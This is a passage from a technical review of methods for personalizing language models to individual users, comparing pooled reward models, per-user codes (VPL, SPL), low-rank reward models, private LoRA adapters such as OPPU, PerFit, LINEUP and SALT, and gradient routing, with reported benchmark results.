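The design assumes that the developer already knows who belongs to which group, that rewards are weighted sums of the frozen features, and that a small number of traits covers what all the groups care about. Under these assumptions, Mukherjee and colleagues derive a bound on the reward model's error that shrinks with the square root of the total number of comparisons. With a separate model for each group, the bound shrinks only with the square root of that group's own number of comparisons. If a minority supplied 100 of 10,000 comparisons, the two bounds would differ tenfold, ignoring constants. The shared model's bound seems too optimistic, though, because it is the same even for a group that has rated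 almost nothing. Even if the shared layer is excellent, the developer can learn how a group weighs the traits only from that group's own ratings.

In their version of the film-review task, the majority wanted concise text and the minority wanted cheerful, fairly concise text. When the minority made up 1% of the total, its average score was 0.687 under SharedRep and 0.590 under MaxMin, compared with 0.808 for an assistant trained on the true rewards. SharedRep also gave the minority a higher score than MaxMin at every larger share they tried, up to 20%.

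The second task was school mathematics, where both groups gave some weight to correct answers, but the majority wanted brevity and the minority wanted step-by-step explanation. SharedRep scored higher when the minority supplied 1%, 5% or 10% of the data, with its largest lead at 5% (0.288 against 0.137). MaxMin led at 15% (0.317 against 0.277) and 20% (0.296 against 0.270). A plausible reason is that when a group supplies enough ratings, a model can learn the group's reward well from those alone, and the shared layer becomes a constraint. But MaxMin's score also fell from 0.239 to 0.137 when the minority's share rose from 1% to 5%, which suggests a lot of chance variation between training runs.

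### Eight methods on the same data

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, compared eight ways of predicting individual users' choices, including two baselines, an untuned reward model and a pooled one. They used three datasets. P-SOUPS has simulated users with deliberately opposed tastes in expertise, informativeness and style. Personal-LLM uses eight existing reward models as stand-ins for people. For TL;DR, they used the five most active human raters' judgements of Reddit post summaries. The table gives the accuracy of three of the methods when trained on the most data.

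| Dataset | Pairs on which any user disagreed | Pooled model | One model per user | Shared model with user codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 100% | 49% | 80% | 86% |
| Personal-LLM | 87% | 74% | 86% | 88% |
| TL;DR | 49% | 64% | 62% | 68% |

The choice of method mattered most where users disagreed most. One of the eight methods put the user's ID at the start of the prompt, and on P-SOUPS it did no better than chance (50%). An ID in the prompt works like the identity feature in the two-user example, which separates people only if it is strong enough.

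Personal-LLM's eighth user agreed with the majority's choices only 33% of the time. Average results hide how poorly the pooled model predicted that user's choices: it was 35% accurate, compared with 71% for a model trained on the user's own ratings. The shared model with user codes was 57% accurate for this user, although it was more accurate than separate models for six of the eight users. This is a rare case of one system showing both useful transfer between users and probable contamination by other users' preferences. It isn't a clean test, because the shared and separate models differ in design as well as in whose data they use.

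Dong and colleagues also report that personalization can reduce safety and reasoning scores, which they call a personalization tax. They took a reward model with a safety score of 92% and trained it further on each dataset. After training on P-SOUPS, the models for individual users averaged 82%, while the pooled model fell to 70%. The pooled model also had the lower safety score on the other two datasets, so personalization can't be the whole cause. Further training on these preferences seems to do damage whether or not the developer separates the users, and the contradictory ratings in P-SOUPS may have added to that damage.

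On TL;DR, where people mostly agreed, pooling did little harm. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha, 2026) divided 21 raters from the same source into two clusters and trained a reward model for each. The two models were right 53.2% and 52.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for a pooled model. All three results are too close to chance to be much evidence about clustering.

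### Compromise or contamination

The best argument for pooling is that each user supplies very little data. This matters most when a preference is weak. If someone picks her favourite length 90% of the time, the majority of just three choices identifies it correctly 97% of the time. If she picks it only 55% of the time, identifying it with 90% reliability takes about 160 comparisons, and few people will rate that many. If most users share the weak preference, a pooled model can find it from a few ratings per user. The results from Dong and colleagues fit this pattern. With 1,000 training comparisons, pooling scored 59% on TL;DR against 56% for individual models, but only 50% on P-SOUPS against their 74%.

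A single reward model is also easier to inspect. A developer can run a fixed set of test pairs through it to see what it favours, and an outside auditor can repeat the check. This would be impractical with a million private reward models. The developer can also change how much each person's choices count, for example by giving everyone equal weight however much they rate. But the scores don't show who lost out. A gap of 0.66 could come from the 70/30 split or from a population in which everyone mildly prefers short answers, and the developer can't tell which without a record of who made each choice.

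Siththaranjan and colleagues offer a partial check when no such record exists. Their method, distributional preference learning, predicts a spread of scores for each answer instead of one number. They tried it on a dataset in which raters judged half the pairs for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. In one version, the text of the answers accounted for 89% and 77% of the variation in scores when the model was trained on each half separately, and for 53% when it was trained on both. A developer can take such a drop as a sign that the data mixes different standards, though a wide spread can also come from inconsistent raters.

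Pooling is easiest to defend as a compromise when a preference affects people other than the user, such as how readily an assistant should help with requests that endanger third parties. Even then, somebody has to choose the weights knowing who will lose. Answer length needs no such compromise, so for the minority the pooled reward is contamination, even if the developer knew about the 30% and pooled the data to save money.

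For a new user who hasn't rated anything, the pooled score may still be the best available guess. In the 70/30 example, it gets the length right for seven new users in ten. Dong and colleagues found that a pooled model correctly predicted 74% of new users' choices on Personal-LLM, while a method designed to adapt quickly reached 83% after 30 comparisons from each user. Once a user has made that many choices, the lack of a better option no longer justifies relying on the pooled score.

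## Reward models that learn a separate code for each user

Poddar and colleagues avoid a pooled reward by giving the reward model a code for each user, a method they call variational preference learning (VPL). A new user compares two to eight pairs of answers in a short survey, and the system turns those choices into the user's code.

### From a few choices to a code

A language model converts each answer, together with its prompt, into a list of numbers. A second network, the encoder, combines the lists for the chosen and rejected answers in each pair, and then combines the pairs. It outputs a mean μ and a variance σ² for each entry of the code, because a few choices leave some doubt about what the user likes. The system draws a code z from this distribution and passes it to the reward model, whose scores r(x, z) are used to predict the user's choices.

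The developer trains the encoder and the reward model together, on many users' choices, to minimise

loss = −log p(the user's choices, given z) + β × KL

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the user's distribution over codes is from a prior shared by all users, a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. For one entry of the code it equals ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²). An entry that matches the prior has a penalty of 0, while one with a mean of 2 and a variance of 0.25 has a penalty of about 2.3. Without this penalty, the encoder could give every training user an arbitrary code that worked like a memorised ID number, and a new user's code would mean very little. The penalty packs the codes together, so the reward model has to give sensible scores for the codes in between.

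When a new user arrives, the encoder reads her survey and no weights change. Her choices therefore can't affect anyone else's answers unless the developer later trains on them.

The reward model learns only differences between scores from comparisons, so it may use a much wider range of scores for one code than for another. This makes it hard to train one assistant for all codes. Poddar and colleagues therefore replace each score with the answer's average predicted chance of beating other answers, given the code. This is again a Borda count, but for one user instead of the crowd. They also had the system choose the survey questions that would be most informative about the user's code. In simulated robot tasks, this gave the same performance with half as many questions.

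The language experiments used artificial users built from a dataset that scores each answer on several qualities. One user, for example, always chose the more helpful answer, and another the more honest one. With these two users, a pooled reward model based on GPT-2 predicted 49.8% of choices and VPL predicted 74.8%. With four kinds of user, the pooled model predicted 53.5% and VPL 61.5%. VPL still beat the pooled model when a quarter of the survey answers were wrong. When half were wrong, VPL did only as well as the pooled model, because the survey contained no information about the user.

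### When the code stops mattering

The encoder uses a user's choices to produce a distribution over codes, called the posterior. Posterior collapse happens when this distribution is roughly the same as the prior for every user and the reward model's scores stop depending on the code. Every user then gets the pooled reward.

This outcome can minimise the total loss. In the earlier 70/30 example, where everyone picks their favourite length 90% of the time, a pooled model's average prediction loss is 0.64 per comparison. A code that revealed the user's group would lower this to 0.33, a reduction of about 0.32. But such a code has an average KL of at least 0.61, the amount of information needed to identify the group. With β = 1 and only one comparison to predict, the code adds at least 0.61 to the total loss and removes 0.32, so the total is lower without it. With two comparisons the two effects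 roughly cancel, and with eight the code reduces the prediction loss by 2.5. A heavy penalty or a short history can therefore make the total loss higher with an informative code than without one. A small minority is at more of a disadvantage, because the pooled model is already right about most people. If only 1% of users preferred long answers, the code would lower the total loss only with four or more comparisons.

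Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that VPL collapses in practice. They trained it on two open Llama models and counted the active entries in the code, which are those with a mean that varied noticeably between users. With four kinds of user, none of the 1,024 entries was active at any of the three penalty strengths they tried. VPL correctly predicted 57.0% and 57.1% of choices on the two models, compared with 57.1% and 57.4% for the pooled model. Replacing a user's code with random noise barely changed the predictions.

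The penalty on the code can't fully explain the collapse, though. Kim and Kim's largest β was 0.00003, so by the arithmetic above, revealing a user's group would have added almost nothing to the loss. With two kinds of user, VPL collapsed on both models at the smallest β but not at a β ten times larger. Kim and Kim suggest that the encoder can't easily extract a stable signal from noisy choices between long texts, and that the reward model can fit the data reasonably well from the answers alone. If the reward model learns to ignore the code, even a tiny penalty can pull the codes back to the prior, because nothing opposes it. This fits their plots of a collapsing run, where the codes carried some signal early in training and then lost it.

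Kim and Kim's evidence on sparse data is also mixed. Their abstract lists sparse data as a cause of collapse, but when they gave VPL two to four choices per user instead of up to eight, the share of active entries in the codes rose from zero to 31%. Accuracy stayed at 56.9%, the same as the pooled model's. With two kinds of user and a moderate penalty, about 90% of the entries were active, but VPL beat the pooled model by only 0.1 percentage points. Codes can therefore differ between users without improving predictions, and a developer who checked only whether the codes differed would miss the problem.

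The tests probably weren't equally hard, which may explain why these results look much worse for VPL than the original ones. When two equally common users disagree on every pair, a pooled model can't be right more than half the time. Poddar and colleagues had removed the pairs on which all users agreed, and their pooled model scored 49.8%. Kim and Kim's pooled model scored over 62% on a dataset with the same name, so their version presumably kept many pairs on which the two users agreed, and a user's code can't improve predictions on those pairs.

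### Training with an imaginary opposite

Kim and Kim's remedy, swap-guided preference learning (SPL), started with an observation about a run that had not collapsed. They took each user's comparisons and reversed every choice, which produced an imaginary user with the opposite tastes. In the healthy run, reversing the choices flipped the sign of the code's mean and left its variance alone. In a collapsed run, neither changed. (This differs from a swap test, which gives the model another user's code.)

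SPL trains the encoder to behave as it did in the healthy run. It adds this term to the loss, with a small weight:

½(1 + cos(μ, μ′)) + η × ½(1 − cos(ℓ, ℓ′))

Here μ and ℓ are the mean and the log of the variance for the real user, μ′ and ℓ′ are those for the imaginary opposite, and η sets how much the variance counts. The cosine is 1 when two lists of numbers point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions, so the first part is zero when the means are opposite, and the second is zero when the log-variances point the same way. If the encoder ignored the user's choices, μ′ would equal μ and the first part would be at its maximum of 1. The reward model itself never trains on the reversed choices, which would teach it that some users prefer dishonest answers.

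The second component changes the shape of the distribution, because a bell curve has one peak but users may form several clusters. SPL passes the code through two further steps that shift and stretch its entries. To control these steps, the encoder produces an extra list of numbers, c, for the user and another, c′, for the imaginary opposite. The shift depends on ½(c − c′), which changes sign when the choices are reversed, and the stretch depends on ½(c + c′), which stays the same. Finally, SPL uses the code to rescale the features of each answer, whereas VPL adds it to the reward model's input.

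The table shows the percentage of choices each method predicted correctly.

| Kinds of user | Base model | Pooled | VPL | SPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Llama 3B | 62.3 | 62.4 | 63.3 |
| Two | Llama 8B | 62.6 | 62.7 | 63.7 |
| Four | Llama 3B | 57.1 | 57.0 | 61.6 |
| Four | Llama 8B | 57.4 | 57.1 | 62.2 |

SPL never collapsed in these tests, and it needed less than 2% more computing time than VPL. It still scored 61.4% on the smaller model with four kinds of user when Kim and Kim reversed a quarter of the choices in the data. However, its lead over pooling shrank from 4.5 points to 1.2 when there were only two to four choices per user, as there would be for new users.

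It is less clear which component accounts for the results. Removing the extra loss term barely changed the larger model's score (62.1% against 62.2%) but lowered the smaller model's by three points. Replacing the split shift-and-stretch steps with a standard version lowered both scores by about two points. The users were artificial, each following one of four fixed rules. Like Poddar and colleagues' language experiments, these experiments measured how well a reward model predicts choices, not the answers that an assistant trained on it would give.

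### Rewards as weighted sums

A simpler design has no encoder. It gives each user what SharedRep-RLHF gives each group, a list of weights on shared features, and that list is the user's code:

rᵢ(x) = wᵢ·φ(x)

Here φ(x) stands for the answer's shared features and wᵢ for user i's weights. The model is called a low-rank reward model because a table of every user's score for every answer would contain only as many independent patterns as there are features. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) treats it as the standard model in recent work on personalization.

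Its weakness is that the shared features can capture only the trade-offs that appear in the training data. Suppose answers differ in brevity and formality, and the training users' weights on the two are (1, 1), (2, 2) and (−1, −1). These users differ in how strongly they feel and in whether they like or dislike the traits, but each weighs the two equally, so their weights lie on one line. A model with the single feature "brevity plus formality" predicts all their choices perfectly, and nothing in the data would lead it to separate the two traits.

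Now D arrives, with weights (3, −1). She likes brief answers and mildly dislikes formal ones. The model can give her only a score of the form

s × (brevity + formality)

and if brevity and formality vary independently in the answers she rates, the best fit has a positive s, because her taste for brevity is the stronger of the two. Offer her a brief, casual answer with features (1, 0) and a longer, formal one with features (0.5, 1). Her true scores are 3 and 0.5, so she would pick the casual answer 92% of the time. With s = 1, the model scores them 1 and 1.5 and favours the formal one. D can rate a thousand more answers without fixing this, since every positive s ranks the pair the same way. She gets the other users' trade-off, with a wish for formality that she never expressed.

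Giving the model a second feature wouldn't help D by itself. The training users can all have a weight of zero on that feature, so their choices fit equally well whatever it measures. In Dong and colleagues' comparison, a shared model with user codes served the outlier worse than a separate model did. That user may have had a problem like D's.

### Who has to be in the training data

Kang's theorem is about when a system of this kind can learn efficiently. In each round, a random user from a fixed, finite population asks a question, the system samples some answers, the user picks one, and the system refits its features and weights to all the choices so far. Regret is how much worse the system's top-ranked answer is than the best available answer, by that user's standards.

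The theorem assumes that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula or its extension to longer lists, and that their rewards are weighted sums of shared features that the model can represent. The set of possible models must also be closed and bounded, with scores that vary continuously. Each user's best answer to a question must beat the second-best by at least a fixed margin, which rules out near-ties.

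The condition on users, called decision-relevant user diversity, requires that any error in the model's shared features that changes the top-ranked answer for somebody also affects somebody's observed choices. Suppose the model has everyone's weights almost right but its shared features are wrong by g(x). User i's score for an answer is then wrong by about wᵢ·g(x). If this changes anyone's top-ranked answer, the average of (wᵢ·g)² over users and answers must stay above some fixed positive amount. Kang proves that if the condition holds, a system that always refits and follows its current best guess keeps its total regret within a fixed limit, however long it runs. If the condition fails, the worst-case regret of any learner in a broad class grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds.

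A simple way to satisfy the condition is for the users' weights to span every feature. With ten features, that takes at least ten users whose weights are linearly independent. A million users on the line in the example would not span two features, but adding D would make them span both. Spanning every feature is sufficient but not necessary, because a feature that never changes anyone's best answer doesn't need to be covered. The diversity that matters is in how people trade one quality against another, and recruiting raters from many countries or age groups doesn't guarantee it.

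A single user like D also has little effect on the average error. The error g = (1, −1) overstates brevity and understates formality by the same amount, so it doesn't change the scores of users with weights (1, 1), but it puts D's scores off by 4. If one user in 1,000 is like D and the rest have weights (1, 1), the average squared error is 0.016. An error of (1, 1), which changes everyone's scores, gives an average of 4. Kang's condition can hold in both cases, but the signal that would correct the first error is 250 times weaker.

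The "only if" half of the theorem, a lower bound for cases where the diversity condition fails, may never apply. Kang also proves a result for a fixed set of recorded choices, where the amount of data needed grows only with the logarithm of the accuracy wanted. That proof requires wrong models to predict choices measurably worse than the right one, and it derives this from the general assumptions without using the diversity condition. This works because a model that predicts every existing user's choices perfectly also ranks the answers correctly for all of them, so it causes no regret. The same reasoning seems to apply when the system learns as it goes. If it does, the diversity condition always holds under Kang's assumptions.

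The example suggests the same thing, because the one-feature model works well for everyone on the line. It fails only for D, who wasn't in the training population, and the theorem doesn't cover new users. The theory of transfer learning that Kang's condition resembles is a better guide for them. It requires the training tasks to cover the directions that later tasks will need.

Kang's simulations don't settle the matter either, because they test only diverse populations. In the online simulation, ten users with ten features made a total of 400,000 choices. Regret grew early and then almost stopped growing, as the theorem predicts. Even in the run where mistakes ended soonest, the last one came after about 103,000 choices, or about 10,000 per user, which is far more than real people would supply.

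### Learning a new user from earlier ones

*Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* tests how much the choices of earlier users help a new user when the system starts with no data. Simulated students arrive one at a time and ask 24 questions each. For every question, the system picks two of six teaching styles, such as a rigorous prover or a patient coach, and the student chooses between the resulting answers. A student's code has seven numbers. Six measure how much the student likes each style, and the seventh measures how closely the student's choices follow another model's rating of which style suits the question.

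The proposed method, CODuel, looks for recurring patterns in the codes of students who have finished. It uses these patterns as the prior for the next student and updates its estimate after every choice. The paper scores a method by the share of avoidable regret it removes, relative to showing random pairs of styles. On three groups of students not used in designing it, CODuel removed 48%, 44% and 46%, while a version that learned each student from scratch removed 30%, 27% and 28%. As more students finished, CODuel's advantage over the from-scratch version grew, from 14% to 16% less regret for the first quarter of students to 27% to 31% less for the last quarter.

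This transfer is useful, but other ways of using the same information can do harm. Two older methods average the codes of earlier users and start each newcomer near that average. On a group of eight hand-written student profiles, both scored 23%, worse than learning from scratch, probably because the average of eight distinct characters describes none of them. On the other two groups, whose students each combined several common traits, one of these methods scored 37% and 38%, well above learning from scratch. CODuel's own performance depends on information about how widely users vary around the average. When the researchers replaced its prior with a single narrow type, regret rose by 9% to 30% on the three groups.

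CODuel turns the prior on only if the prior has been predicting earlier users' choices better than learning from scratch would. In a simulated population whose members had nothing in common, CODuel without this safeguard had 13% more regret than learning from scratch. With the safeguard, there was no detectable difference.

However, the check averages over all the users so far, so it can't protect an unusual student in a population where the prior usually helps. For such students, CODuel reserves part of the prior for people unlike anyone it has seen. The reserved share is 20/(20 + n) after n users, which is 71% after eight users but only 5% after 350. If a student arrives after 350 others, and the learned patterns give each of the student's choices a 20% chance while the reserved part gives it 50%, each choice shifts the odds by a factor of 2.5. CODuel would then favour the reserved part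 after four choices. The student gets badly chosen answers at the start of the session, but the answers should improve from there. The paper reports that the benefit varies between profiles, and it offers no guarantee against harmful transfer. It also used a language model to simulate the students. On a sample of comparisons, the model agreed with each of two human judges about 73% of the time, while the judges agreed with each other 70% of the time.

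### What the code leaves shared

As a user makes more choices, a misleading prior loses its influence, but misleading shared features do not. In D's case, her choices can only adjust the weights on features learned from other people's data. In VPL and SPL, the encoder that interprets a user's choices was also trained on everyone's data. If that data included no one with D's tastes, the encoder may map her preference for brief, casual answers to the nearest pattern it learned.

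Training on one user also continues to move the scores of others, even if their codes stay exactly the same. Take a reward model with the score

s = z·(F x)

where z is the user's code, x lists the features of a request and answer, and F is a table of weights that all users share. A step of size η that raises A's score changes F, and B's score changes by

η (z_A·z_B)(x_A·x_B)

This is the earlier formula for the overlap between two users' requests, multiplied by the overlap between their codes. If the codes are at right angles, A's feedback has no effect on B. If they point in opposite directions, A's feedback moves B's score the opposite way, which is right for two people who disagree about everything. If posterior collapse has given everyone the same code, the overlap between codes is the same for every pair of users, and the model behaves like a pooled one.

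Codes therefore reduce contamination only to the extent that they reflect the relevant disagreement. Suppose a model had both features from the example, and A's code was (1, 1) and D's was (3, −1). The overlap is 3 − 1 = 2, which is positive because their agreement about brevity outweighs their disagreement about formality. When A picks an answer because it is formal, the training step also raises D's score for similar answers, although D dislikes formality. Training on D's own choices would counteract this, but a user who only filled in a survey has no choices in the training data.

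## Private adapters on a shared network

A private adapter stores what the system learns from a user in extra weights used only for that user's requests, whereas a user code leaves most of what the system learns in shared weights.

### The low-rank update

LoRA stands for low-rank adaptation. If W is one of the network's frozen weight tables and h is the list of numbers going into it, the output is normally Wh. An adapter changes this to

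Wh + U(Vh)

where V has 8 rows and 4,096 columns, and U has 4,096 rows and 8 columns. V reduces the input to eight numbers, each the inner product of h with one row of V, and U turns those eight numbers into a change in the output. Eight is the adapter's rank. However long the developer trains it, the adapter can push this table's output along only eight directions at a time, which are the columns of U.

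Developers often adapt two tables per layer, the query and value tables, which help determine which earlier words the network uses and what it takes from them. An adapter with 65,536 numbers per table has 131,072 per layer, or 4.19 million across the 32 layers of Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta with about 7 billion weights.

A rank-1 adapter adds u(v·h) to a layer's output, where h is the layer's input. The vector v determines how strongly an input triggers the adapter, and u is the change it makes when v·h is 1. Suppose a user's adapter has learned to shorten explanations, and v·h is 1 for her finance questions but 0.3 when she asks for a condolence letter. The letter gets 30% of the push towards brevity, whether or not she wants it short. This may be why the adapters in *User as Engram* did so much damage on unrelated text.

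### One adapter per user

*Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning* (Tan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) introduced OPPU, which trains a private adapter for each user. The researchers tested it on LaMP, a benchmark built from people's records, with tasks such as tagging films the way a particular user would. For each task, they set aside the 100 users with the longest histories and taught Llama-2-7B the task by training it on everyone else's data. They then froze the model and trained a separate adapter on each of the 100 histories.

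The adapters raised accuracy on film tagging from 47.8% to 60.0% and cut the average error in predicting product ratings from 0.223 to 0.179 stars. They also stayed accurate when a user's past records had little to do with the current question. In a test on choosing citations, Tan and colleagues kept only the 100 records least similar to the question. The accuracy of a system that pasted past records into the prompt fell from 65.9% to 62.6%, while the private adapters stayed at 68.3%.

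The shared model was frozen before any training on the 100 test users' data, so no test user could affect another. However, it had been trained on other people's data, and in a real product those people would be customers too.

A comparison in *PerFit* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much of OPPU's performance comes from the shared step. The table shows accuracy with shared training only, with an adapter trained for each user (apparently without the shared step), and with OPPU, which combines the two.

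| Task | Shared training only | Private adapter only | OPPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| News categorization | 78.7% | 59.1% | 81.0% |
| Film tagging | 47.8% | 52.8% | 60.0% |

Most of the improvement on news came from the shared step. On films, people's own data helped more than everyone else's, perhaps because film tags depend more on taste. These users all had long histories, so private adapters would presumably do worse for ordinary users.

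### A shift for everyone and a shift for each person

Liu and colleagues' method, PerFit, changes the model's hidden state, the list of numbers that passes from layer to layer, and leaves the weights unchanged. To find where personal information appears in the hidden state, they ran each user's questions with and without relevant personal records in the prompt and took the difference between the two average hidden states. On the three tasks they analysed, one to four directions accounted for 80% of the variation in these differences, though reaching 95% took between 20 and 203. Users' differences mostly pointed the same way along the leading direction but scattered around zero along the others.

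PerFit trains a collective shift on everyone's data, then adds a personal shift for each user. On average it needed 92.3% fewer parameters than OPPU, and it matched or beat OPPU on the main measure in five of six tasks. But part of the collective shift may be unrelated to preferences, because adding records to a prompt also changes its length and format for every user.

A collective shift can help most users while leaving others worse off. Suppose that 70% of users want a shift of −1 (shorter answers) and 30% want +1 (longer ones). The collective shift with the lowest average squared error is −0.4. If each user has only enough data for personal training to cover half the remaining distance, the majority ends up at −0.7 and the minority at +0.3. Without the collective shift, they would have reached −0.5 and +0.5. The collective shift therefore reduces the average distance from what people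 want from 0.5 to 0.42, but increases the minority's distance from 0.5 to 0.7.

### How much of an adapter is personal

Sui and colleagues tried to measure how much of an OPPU adapter is specific to its owner. Tan and colleagues had found that different users' adapters were fairly similar, with cosine similarities mostly between 0.4 and 0.7. But adapters that start training from the same random numbers may stay similar even when their owners' preferences differ. Sui and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing the products UV, which determine how an adapter changes the output.

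They trained separate adapters for 49 to 101 users on each of four tasks. For each adapted table, they found the 32 output directions that best captured one group of users' updates, then measured how much of another user's update D lay along them:

coverage = ‖QᵀD‖² / ‖D‖²

Q holds the 32 directions, and the squared double bars mean the sum of the squares of all the entries. Average coverage ranged from 54.1% to 67.9%, depending on the task. Random directions would cover about 0.78%, which is 32 divided by 4,096.

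This doesn't mean that users want the same things more than half the time, because squaring removes the sign. If one user's update pushes towards short answers and another's pushes equally hard towards long ones, each covers the other completely, but a shared update in that direction would do harm.

Much of the overlap also seems to come from the task. As a control, Sui and colleagues shuffled the training examples among imaginary users, kept the group sizes the same, and trained an adapter for each. Directions from these adapters covered 37.7% to 53.6% of real users' updates. Directions from real users' adapters covered 14.3 to 21.0 percentage points more, so grouping the data by person reveals something extra that people have in common.

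Sui and colleagues next tested whether the same directions are useful to different users. They slightly strengthened each of eight shared directions in a user's adapter and calculated whether the loss on a given question would rise or fall, which ranks the directions by how much they help with that question. They compared rankings using Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones.

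| Task | Two questions from one user | Questions from different users |
|---|---|---|
| Film tagging | 0.145 | 0.008 |
| News categorization | 0.400 | 0.059 |

So what helps one user is almost unrelated to what helps another. Some of the gap may come from the adapters, because only questions from the same user shared one. Agreement is low even among one user's questions. Differences between those questions accounted for 82.7% of the variation on film tagging and 61.3% on news. A private adapter applies the same update to every question, so it is bound to apply some preferences to questions they don't cover.

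The last experiment was the swap test mentioned earlier, in which a user's own history helped on both tasks and a random donor's did not. It used the shared model without adapters. Sui and colleagues calculated the change to the hidden state that would reduce the loss fastest on a history, did the same for the user's new questions, and took the inner product of the two. As with the earlier gradient overlaps, a positive result means that learning from the history should help with the questions. The researchers also tried a donor whose history had a mix of labels similar to the user's. On film tagging, neither donor's history had a clear effect. On news, both donors' averages were negative, so either history would have made the answers slightly worse.

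That is some evidence that another person's data can do harm. But Sui and colleagues had first subtracted the average correction for each label, which removes much of what users have in common, so a donor's complete history might still have helped on balance.

### Eight private numbers

LINEUP, the system they built from these findings, puts nearly everything in the shared part. It has 32 small low-rank updates, called factors, learned from many users' data. The user's history gives each factor a score, and the system keeps the top 4 or 16, depending on the task. The current question then adjusts the scores, and the system mixes four factors into one update

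D = Σ wₖFₖ

where Fₖ is a factor and the weights wₖ are positive and add up to 1. This lets the update change from question to question, which a private adapter can't do.

In LINEUP, the only part specific to each user is a code of eight numbers, which controls a correction to the hidden state in one to three middle layers. A shared formula computes an initial code from the user's history. Ten training steps on the user's own examples then adjust the code, with a penalty for moving far from its initial value. For news categorization, the shared parts hold 75.6 million numbers. An OPPU adapter has 4.19 million per user, so LINEUP needs less storage once there are 17 users.

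The table shows the results on LaMP. For the three writing tasks, the measure is the word overlap between the model's text and the user's own text.

| Task | Measure | Shared training only | OPPU | PerFit | LINEUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film tagging | Accuracy | 47.0% | 61.9% | 63.2% | 64.5% |
| News categorization | Accuracy | 78.3% | 80.1% | 81.8% | 82.2% |
| Product ratings | Error in stars (lower is better) | 0.491 | 0.441 | 0.440 | 0.390 |
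| News headlines | Word overlap | 0.186 | 0.216 | 0.207 | 0.222 |
| Scholarly titles | Word overlap | 0.477 | 0.535 | 0.524 | 0.564 |
| Tweets | Word overlap | 0.520 | 0.564 | 0.526 | 0.594 |

LINEUP's lead over PerFit on news is smaller than the variation between LINEUP's training runs, but its leads on ratings, titles and tweets look reliable.

The eight numbers contribute little. Without them, LINEUP still got 63.4% on film tagging, so the shared factors account for 16.4 of its 17.5 points of improvement over shared training alone. When Sui and colleagues gave each user a random set of factors instead of one based on their history, accuracy fell to 49.7%. The history therefore matters a great deal, mainly because the system uses it to select among things it learned from other people. The history also influences the answer to every question, so the eight numbers are not the only personal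 part of LINEUP.

The study did not test for leakage between users. The test users supplied no data for the shared parts, so they couldn't affect one another, but on film tagging the shared parts were built with data from a pool of 829 other people. Sui and colleagues did not remove any of those people's data and retrain to see whose answers changed. The scores are also averages, which could hide outliers like the one Dong and colleagues reported.

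### What isolation costs

Suppose a developer freezes a base model trained on none of its users' data. User B's adapter depends only on the base model and B's own history, and B's answers depend only on the base model, the adapter and what B asks. Removing user A's data from the system would therefore not change B's answers, apart from random variation, however much the two users' gradients overlap. The developer can also remove everything the system learned from A by erasing A's adapter and history, without retraining anything.

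Each component trained on many people's data weakens both properties. If A's data helped train PerFit's collective shift, deleting her personal shift leaves her contribution to the collective one in place. If her data helped train LINEUP, deleting her code removes eight numbers but leaves her influence on 75.6 million shared ones. To remove that influence with certainty, the developer would have to retrain the shared parts without her data. One person among hundreds probably has little influence, but the influence of a majority doesn't shrink as the population grows.

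As with pooled reward models, the case for sharing is strongest when users supply little data. When Sui and colleagues tested news categorization with only one past record per user, LINEUP was right 80.6% of the time and OPPU 79.3%. On a measure that gives each news category equal weight, OPPU did no better than the model without personalization. Private adapters also become harder to store and load as the number of users grows. At about 8.4 megabytes each, a million of them would take up 8.4 terabytes, and the system has to move a user's adapter into the processor's limited memory when that user sends a request.

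Still, the shared part may not need users' data. The shuffled-data control suggests that much of what it supplies is knowledge of the task, which a developer could try to get from other sources.

Li, Wang and colleagues take this approach in *Pin Once, Swap Light* (2026). They particularly criticize systems that keep updating the shared part as new users arrive, because each newcomer's data silently changes the system for everyone already there. As in a reward model with user codes, B's answers can then change although his code stays the same. For example, B's code might represent a preference for short answers. If later users with the same preference also like slang, the shared part may learn to use slang for every code that represents it, including B's. Li and colleagues infer this problem from how such systems work and didn't test one, so the size of the effect is unclear.

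In their own method, SALT, the provider trains a shared adapter of rank 16 on public datasets in one field, such as mathematics, and freezes it. It then trains a private adapter of rank 1 or 2 for each customer. The weights for customer i are

W + γW̄ + δᵢ

where W̄ is the shared adapter's update, γ sets its strength, and δᵢ is the private update. Because private data changes only δᵢ, customers stay isolated and the provider can delete any of them without affecting the rest.

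The evidence that this works well is mixed. The shared adapters were trained on four of the eight test datasets, so the results are more informative on the three new datasets for which Li and colleagues trained private adapters. With rank 1, SALT scored 86.2% on simple arithmetic problems, against 11.0% for ordinary private adapters. It scored 34.3% against 34.8% on algebra questions and 19.3% against 16.0% on programming problems. The arithmetic problems probably resemble the public training data closely, which would explain the large gain on them.

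These tasks also have right answers. Arithmetic is the same for every user, so a public dataset can teach it, but public data may not contain the trade-offs that a product's users make between, say, brevity and formality. SALT would at least not limit an unusual user to the shared directions, as a low-rank reward model limited D, because even a rank-1 adapter can push the output in a direction that the shared part lacks.

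### Sending updates to chosen weights

A developer who wants to train one network on everybody's data could try to control which weights each person's data updates. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to do this. During training, the method multiplies parts of the gradient by a mask that depends on the example. Where the mask is 1, the example updates the weights as usual, and where it is 0, the example doesn't change them. The mask doesn't change how the network computes its output.

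Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and reconstruct the images from them. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to one half of the numbers and 5 to 9 to the other half, with a penalty that encouraged the network to use few numbers. They then trained a separate decoder on the half for 5 to 9. It could reconstruct those digits but produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4.

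They also used routing to remove a subject from a small language model trained on children's stories. They added neurons, routed words from stories about forests and trees to those neurons, and deleted them after training. When only some of the forest stories had labels, this removed the subject better than leaving the labelled stories out of training, because of an effect they call absorption. In absorption, a region also picks up related material that nobody routed to it. In another model, they routed the word "California" to a single number in the hidden state, and that number also came to represent Oregon, Texas and Sacramento.

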